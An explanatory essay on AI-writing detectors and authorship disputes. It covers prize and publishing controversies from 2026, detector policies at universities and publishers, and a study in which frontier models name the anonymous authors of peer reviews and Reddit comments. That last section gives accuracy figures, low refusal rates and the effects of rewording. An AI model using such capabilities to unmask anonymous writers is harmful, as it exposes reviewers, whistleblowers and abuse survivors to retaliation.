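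| Claim | What a detector can contribute | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| A model wrote the words | A verdict with a measurable error rate | Chat logs, an admission, or the draft from before any AI editing |
| A model supplied the ideas | A less certain verdict, from a tool such as IdeaLens | Notes and outlines older than the text, or questions to the author |
| The named person is the author | Nothing direct | A record of the writing, or work done under supervision |

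### Six disputes from 2026

#### *Shy Girl*

Mia Ballard self-published the horror novel *Shy Girl* in February 2025, and Hachette released it in Britain that fall. Readers complained for months about its odd, repetitive phrasing. According to FutureParty's *Shy Girl Novel Is Pulled From Publishing*, Pangram's founder Max Spero tested the book and got the 78 percent result, and the *New York Times* ran several detection tools itself. Publishers Weekly's *While AI Discourse Rages, Publishing Has More Questions Than Answers* (2026) reports that Hachette withdrew the novel shortly after the *Times* approached it with this evidence.

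Ballard told the *Times* that her own writing was original, but that a friend who edited the book had used generative AI without her knowledge. The detector's score can't confirm or rule out this account, because a novel that Ballard wrote and a friend ran through a chatbot could get the same score as one that a chatbot drafted for her. Ballard's manuscript from before the edit could settle the dispute over who used the model and how much of the book already existed.

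Hachette canceled a book, citing its commitment to "original creative expression and storytelling." Rachel Noorda, who researches the book industry, told Publishers Weekly that limits on AI use tend to reflect a market position more than a purely ethical principle. She also asked how authors who haven't used AI will prove it when accusations become more common.

#### Two prizewinning stories

In May 2026 the Commonwealth Foundation named the Trinidadian writer Jamir Nazir a regional winner of its short story prize for "The Serpent in the Grove." Scroll.in reports that the writer and researcher Nabeel Qureshi then pointed to passages he considered typical of ChatGPT. ITWeb Africa's *AI authorship ends Granta’s partnership with Commonwealth short story* reports that the AI detector Pangram also flagged the story. The foundation first replied that the writers had "personally stated that no AI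 was used," according to AFP's *Commonwealth-winning short story faces allegations of being written by AI*. These statements did not establish who wrote the story, since a writer who had used AI would have said the same.

*Granta* asked Claude about the story it had published. Rausing (2026), in *Rausing Statement*, quotes Claude's answer that the story was "almost certainly not produced unaided by a human." The answer ended more cautiously, with mention of a few passages in the story that did not fit the pattern.

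Farook (2026) explains in *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize Update* that the foundation looked for evidence outside the text. It questioned all five regional winners about how they had worked and examined their drafts, time-stamped documents and notes. It used no AI tools because of concerns about consent for unpublished work, and it regards such tools as useful indicators but not conclusive evidence. The foundation concluded that AI had not written the winning stories. Nazir later won the overall prize, and *Granta* ended its partnership with the competition.

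Drafts and interviews can show where a story's ideas came from as well as its words, so this was a better inquiry than running more detectors. But the foundation described only the types of evidence, not what the drafts contained. Outsiders have to trust its judgment, even though it had an interest in defending its own judges' decision. If the foundation was right, Pangram and Claude were both wrong about the same story.

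A similar accusation arose in October over the Caine Prize for African Writing, which had awarded $10,000 to the Zimbabwean writer Simbarashe Kundizeza for "The Blue Fighter." According to Mutsaka (2026), in *Zimbabwe’s Caine Prize winner rejects claim he used AI*, *The Atlantic* reported that Pangram had labeled the whole story AI-generated except for an excerpt from another author's poem. Kundizeza denied using AI and said that characters and settings came from his own life. The Caine Prize opened an internal review on October 11 and announced a month later that the award stood. allAfrica's *Author Simbarashe Kundizeza Cleared of AI Allegations* (2026) also reports that the review cleared him.

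The poem shows that a "human" verdict does not identify who wrote a text. The only passage Pangram attributed to a person was one Kundizeza had not written.

#### An op-ed and a column

The dispute over Stanley Druckenmiller's op-ed in the *Wall Street Journal* was the easiest to settle, because he confirmed that he had used AI, though he contested how much. The economist Claudia Sahm had posted a Pangram result of "100 percent," but in NOTUS's *Billionaire Stanley Druckenmiller’s WSJ Op-Ed Criticizing Bessent Was Written With AI*, Druckenmiller denied that AI had written "the whole thing" and said he had rejected many of its suggestions. Both accounts could be accurate, because an author can reject many AI suggestions and still publish text that AI wrote, and a detector analyzes only the published text.

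The admission didn't show where the argument came from. Paul Gigot, the *Journal*'s opinion editor, vouched for the op-ed based on the paper's long relationship with Druckenmiller. That relationship is a reason to believe the op-ed states his real opinion, but it is weaker evidence that he thought of each supporting point, since people can sincerely adopt an argument that a chatbot offers them.

Druckenmiller was using another sense of authorship when he said, "My name is on the piece. It's my message." In this sense, the author is whoever takes responsibility for a text, which is how readers have long treated speeches and ghostwritten columns. Detectors can't test who takes responsibility, and they don't need to, because the byline already establishes it.

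Earlier that month, the *Financial Times* had added a note to a column by the Harvard economist Ricardo Hausmann, saying that AI had condensed a longer draft before submission and that the paper's editorial code bans AI from the writing process. The *Journal* found no breach of its own policies and added no disclosure to the op-ed it ran, according to Nover (2026), in *Wall Street Journal defends billionaire's use of AI to write op-ed*. Both papers seem to have published human ideas in AI prose, but only the *Financial Times* had a rule against it, so even a perfect detector would not have resolved their difference.

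#### A ghostwriter's sample

Sally McGraw, a nonfiction writer for more than 20 years, sent a prospective client a writing sample and learned that several detectors had flagged it as AI-generated. She told NPR that she had written it all herself (*Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?*, 2026). The client paid for the sample but hired someone else, citing experience and fit. McGraw believes the flags cost her the job, but she didn't press the matter and nobody examined her drafts, so the case remains unresolved.

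Agreement among several detectors is weaker evidence against a writer than it seems, because detectors often make the same mistakes. The seven detectors that Liang and colleagues tested in 2023 all wrongly flagged the same fifth of the TOEFL essays. If their errors had been independent, all seven would have flagged at most about 3 percent of the essays.

One cause of shared errors is that language models predict the text they trained on unusually well, as the computer scientist Chris Callison-Burch told NPR. This may explain why a detector in 2022 labeled a passage from Janelle Shane's 2019 book as machine-written with 98.7 percent confidence. It can't explain McGraw's result, because her sample was unpublished.

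Neil Clarke, who edits the science-fiction magazine *Clarkesworld*, thinks a suspicious submission "should end in rejection, not an accusation." This protects a writer's reputation, but it also makes mistakes harder to find, since a writer who gets an ordinary rejection has no accusation to contest.

### How universities use detector scores

A student can break the rules by submitting a chatbot's prose, a chatbot's argument or a friend's essay. A detector is most useful for catching the chatbot's prose and useless for catching the friend's essay. Typically, a lecturer notices a high score and refers the work to a panel, which decides whether misconduct is more likely than not. Turnitin advises institutions not to treat its score as the sole basis for action against a student, so in principle the score is only grounds for an inquiry. In practice, a student who kept no drafts has little evidence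 to rebut the score, which can shift the burden of proof to the student.

Some universities have stopped using AI detection scores. Vanderbilt turned off Turnitin's AI detector in August 2023, reasoning that a false positive rate of 1 percent would have meant about 750 wrongly flagged papers among the 75,000 it had submitted the year before. Australian Catholic University dropped the tool in March 2025, after a year with nearly 6,000 allegations of misconduct, most of them about AI. It had dismissed about a quarter of the referrals. The University of Cape Town dropped the tool in October 2025, and Curtin University did so in January 2026. These decisions concern Turnitin's tool, so they are not evidence about the error rates of detectors in general. They show that a university can reject a detector even when most of its flags may be right, because a wrong flag harms a student.

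Courts have mostly examined how an institution reached its decision, not whether detectors work. In early 2026 a New York judge overturned Adelphi University's finding against a student whose essay Turnitin had flagged, and ordered the university to clear the student's record.

The outcome was different in a 2024 case about a Massachusetts high school, where the school had evidence beyond a detector score. Turnitin had flagged a student's history project, but the document's revision history also showed about 52 minutes of work, compared with seven to nine hours for most classmates, and the project cited books that don't exist. A federal judge declined to order the school to change the student's grade. The detector contributed to both cases, but the Massachusetts school could have supported its accusation without it.

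### What a conference or publisher could enforce

Academic publishing has rules about several acts, and a detector can help with only some of them. For 2026, the machine-learning conference ICLR required authors and reviewers to disclose any use of a language model and held them responsible for whatever they submitted. In 2025, Springer Nature's policy did not allow a model to be an author. It required authors to document their use of one, except for AI-assisted copy editing of text they had written, and asked reviewers not to upload manuscripts to generative AI tools.

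| Rule | What a detector could show | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose any use of a model | AI wording in a paper with no disclosure | A model that suggested the hypothesis, found the literature or wrote the code |
| Copy editing needs no declaration, but generated text does | That a model probably chose many of the words | Whether the author had already written the same content |
| Do not upload a manuscript under review | AI wording in the review, which is a reason to ask | A reviewer who uploaded the paper and then wrote the review by hand |
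| Take responsibility for the content | Nothing | Everything, though checking the references and data would reveal some failures |

The exemption for copy editing causes the most trouble. Two papers can contain equally machine-like sentences even if one author wrote a full draft and the other gave an AI only a few instructions. An editor would need to see the drafts to tell permitted editing from undeclared AI use.

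The number of reviewers a conference accuses could also depend on which detector it uses. Pangram's EditLens labeled almost five times as many of the ICLR 2026 reviews fully AI-generated as Sem-Detect did. A conference that automatically punished reviewers based on a detector's labels would be adopting its developer's definition of "fully AI-generated" as its own rule.

A reference to a paper that doesn't exist is often better grounds for action than a detector's score. Anyone can check the reference, the author can respond, and including it is irresponsible whether a person or a model invented it.

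### Evidence from the writing process

Records of how someone wrote a text can help answer questions that the finished text leaves open, but a determined cheat can fake or avoid most of these records.

**Drafts and version history** show when each passage appeared and what the writer changed. A document that grows over two weeks, with false starts and deleted paragraphs, is good evidence of human work. A large block that appears all at once is a reason to ask questions, though the writer may have pasted it from another file. Version history can't show whether the writer was copying from another window. A student who slowly retypes a chatbot's essay will also leave a gradual record, though it may contain unusually few revisions.

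Writing logs record details such as individual keystrokes, pauses and pasted text. They make it easier to recognize when someone has retyped existing text, because people tend to stop and rework sentences more when composing than when copying. But writers have to accept surveillance before anyone suspects them, and software can imitate human typing. The logs also provide little evidence of where the ideas came from, since a writer may have taken them from a chatbot before opening the document.

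**Oral questioning** tests whether the named author understands the text. An examiner can ask why an essay rejects a particular objection, or what the student left out. A student who can explain those choices at least understands the ideas, but may have studied a chatbot's essay before the interview. An honest student may also freeze, especially in a second language. Questioning is better evidence about ideas than about wording, since few people can explain why they chose each phrase.

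**Comparison with earlier writing** is the only one of these methods that uses the text itself to test whether a particular person wrote it. It requires samples that the person certainly wrote without help, preferably in the same genre and from about the same time. When people contrasted Kundizeza's winning story with his earlier work, he objected that writers change styles and can improve substantially over five or more years. This objection is strong when the samples are old or few.

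Accusations can also make the comparison less reliable. McGraw now avoids certain words and constructions, has given up em dashes and sometimes leaves out commas, hoping to make her writing look human. Her new writing may therefore differ from her old writing because of a detector's result.

#### How much should drafts count against a flag?

The answer depends on how accurate the detector is and how easily a cheat could produce convincing drafts. Suppose one text in ten is AI-generated, the detector catches 97 percent of AI texts, and 90 percent of honest writers can show convincing drafts. The table shows the chance that a flagged text is AI-generated.

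| False positive rate | Flag alone | With drafts that 10% of AI users could fake | With drafts that 1% could fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 91.5% | 54.5% | 10.7% |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99.2% | 92.3% |

With a false positive rate of 1 percent, the odds that a flagged text is AI-generated are 97 to 9. The calculation multiplies these odds by the ratio of the two groups' chances of having such drafts, 0.01/0.90. This reduces the odds to about 0.12 to 1, a probability of 10.7 percent.

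When an ordinary detector flags a text, good drafts can change the conclusion from probable cheating to probable innocence, but if the detector is extremely accurate, they might not be enough. This doesn't show that prize juries were wrong to clear their winners, because the very low error rates were measured on collections of ordinary English text and may not hold for literary prose from Trinidad or Zimbabwe. An investigator who doesn't know the false positive rate for a particular writer can't tell which case applies.

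Asking for drafts also disadvantages people who write by hand, work offline or delete old files, because they may have no record of their work. An institution that plans to ask for drafts after a detector flags a text should therefore tell writers in advance to keep them.

### Naming the author from the text alone

A frontier model can sometimes name the person who wrote a text without any of these records. Desai and colleagues gave models one text at a time and asked who wrote it, without providing web access, a list of candidates or writing samples. The most important test used 15,136 peer reviews by 3,342 reviewers for ICML 2020, a machine-learning conference. Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' identities had been public, so the models could not have memorized the answers. Hal Daumé III, one of the researchers and a program co-chair of that conference, ran this test alone, with approval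 from an ethics board.

| Model | ICML reviews attributed to the right person |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 55.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 48.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 37.7% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 22.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.4% |

In these figures, a guess counts as correct even if the name differs slightly, such as by an abbreviated first name. Fable scored 50.2 percent when names had to match exactly. On a sample of 2,000 reviews, giving Fable the 3,672 names on the conference's public list of reviewers raised its accuracy from 55.4 to 76.1 percent. Some reviewers had kept their names off the list, so the highest possible score was 84.1 percent.

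Fable could also identify authors outside machine learning. On texts newer than its training data, it named the reviewer of 78 percent of the reviews from Nature Portfolio journals (excluding reviews that Pangram labeled AI) and the username behind 31 percent of Reddit comments. Its stated confidence also helped indicate when it might be wrong. On the public texts, when it stated a confidence of at least 25 percent, it was right 87 percent of the time.

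#### Why familiarity matters

A model can identify only people whose writing it is, in effect, already familiar with. Desai and colleagues gave Fable only a person's name and asked it to rate its familiarity with that person from 0 to 3. Fable identified none of the ICML reviewers it rated 0, but correctly attributed 76 percent of the reviews by those it rated 3. On Reddit, its accuracy was 2 percent for users with no activity in a forum over the previous year and 69 percent for those with more than 500 posts and comments there. In fiction, it correctly attributed 4 percent of stories by writers without a profile on the book site Goodreads and every story by writers with more than 10,000 ratings.

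More computation can partly help when a model knows an author only slightly. Raising Fable's reasoning effort from the lowest to the highest setting increased its accuracy by about 36 percentage points for Reddit accounts it knew only slightly, though the size of the gain is uncertain because this group had only 19 accounts. The setting made almost no difference for accounts it knew well.

Much of the evidence for who wrote a text comes from its subject matter. Fable named the reviewer in 80 percent of public reviews that cited the reviewer's own work and 17 percent of those that did not. In a test on 34 recent papers, Opus 5.5 guessed researchers in the field from five topic keywords, and 12 percent of its guesses included an author of the paper. This rose to 53 percent with the title and abstract, and with the full text the model named an author of 76 percent of the papers. Knowing who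 works on a subject therefore explains much of the result but not all of it.

#### Naming is not verifying

The method works best for prominent writers and worst for the people institutions most often need to check. The model cannot identify a student who has published nothing, so it will output someone else's name or none, and neither result would be evidence of cheating. Even for the ICML reviews, treating a wrong name as proof of false authorship would have led to false accusations over 44.5 percent of the reviews.

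Matching a text to a writer's style doesn't prove that the writer wrote it, because models can imitate people they recognize. Desai and colleagues had Opus 5.5 write two Reddit comments in the style of each of 565 accounts, given only the username and the forum. For 74 of the 166 accounts that it knew well and had identified from real comments, the model attributed at least one of its own imitations to the account it was imitating. The test doesn't show that human readers would be fooled.

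#### The cost to anonymity

Author identification threatens anonymous writers more than it helps investigators. A reviewer who rejects a paper could face retaliation from its authors, and a whistleblower or survivor of abuse could face much worse. Someone trying to unmask them can use a method that sometimes fails, as long as it indicates when it is probably right. When asked through the API to name an author, Fable and Opus refused less than 2 percent of the time. Fable refused for 323 of 1,258 Reddit comments when the request came through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, so companies could make refusals more common.

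Writers can do little to avoid being identified. Deleting old posts doesn't remove what an existing model has learned from them. Rewording helps more, but its effect varies. When Gemini 4 Argon rewrote 398 private reviews contributed by six researchers, the share that Opus and Argon attributed correctly fell from about 41 percent to about 15 percent. Among 34 stories by authors very familiar to Opus, it named the authors of 32 before rewording and an average of 27.5 afterward.

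A reviewer who uses a model to disguise their style is harder to identify, but a detector may then flag the review as AI-written. A conference that bans AI prose to ensure that people write the reviews would also ban one of the few ways reviewers can protect their anonymity.
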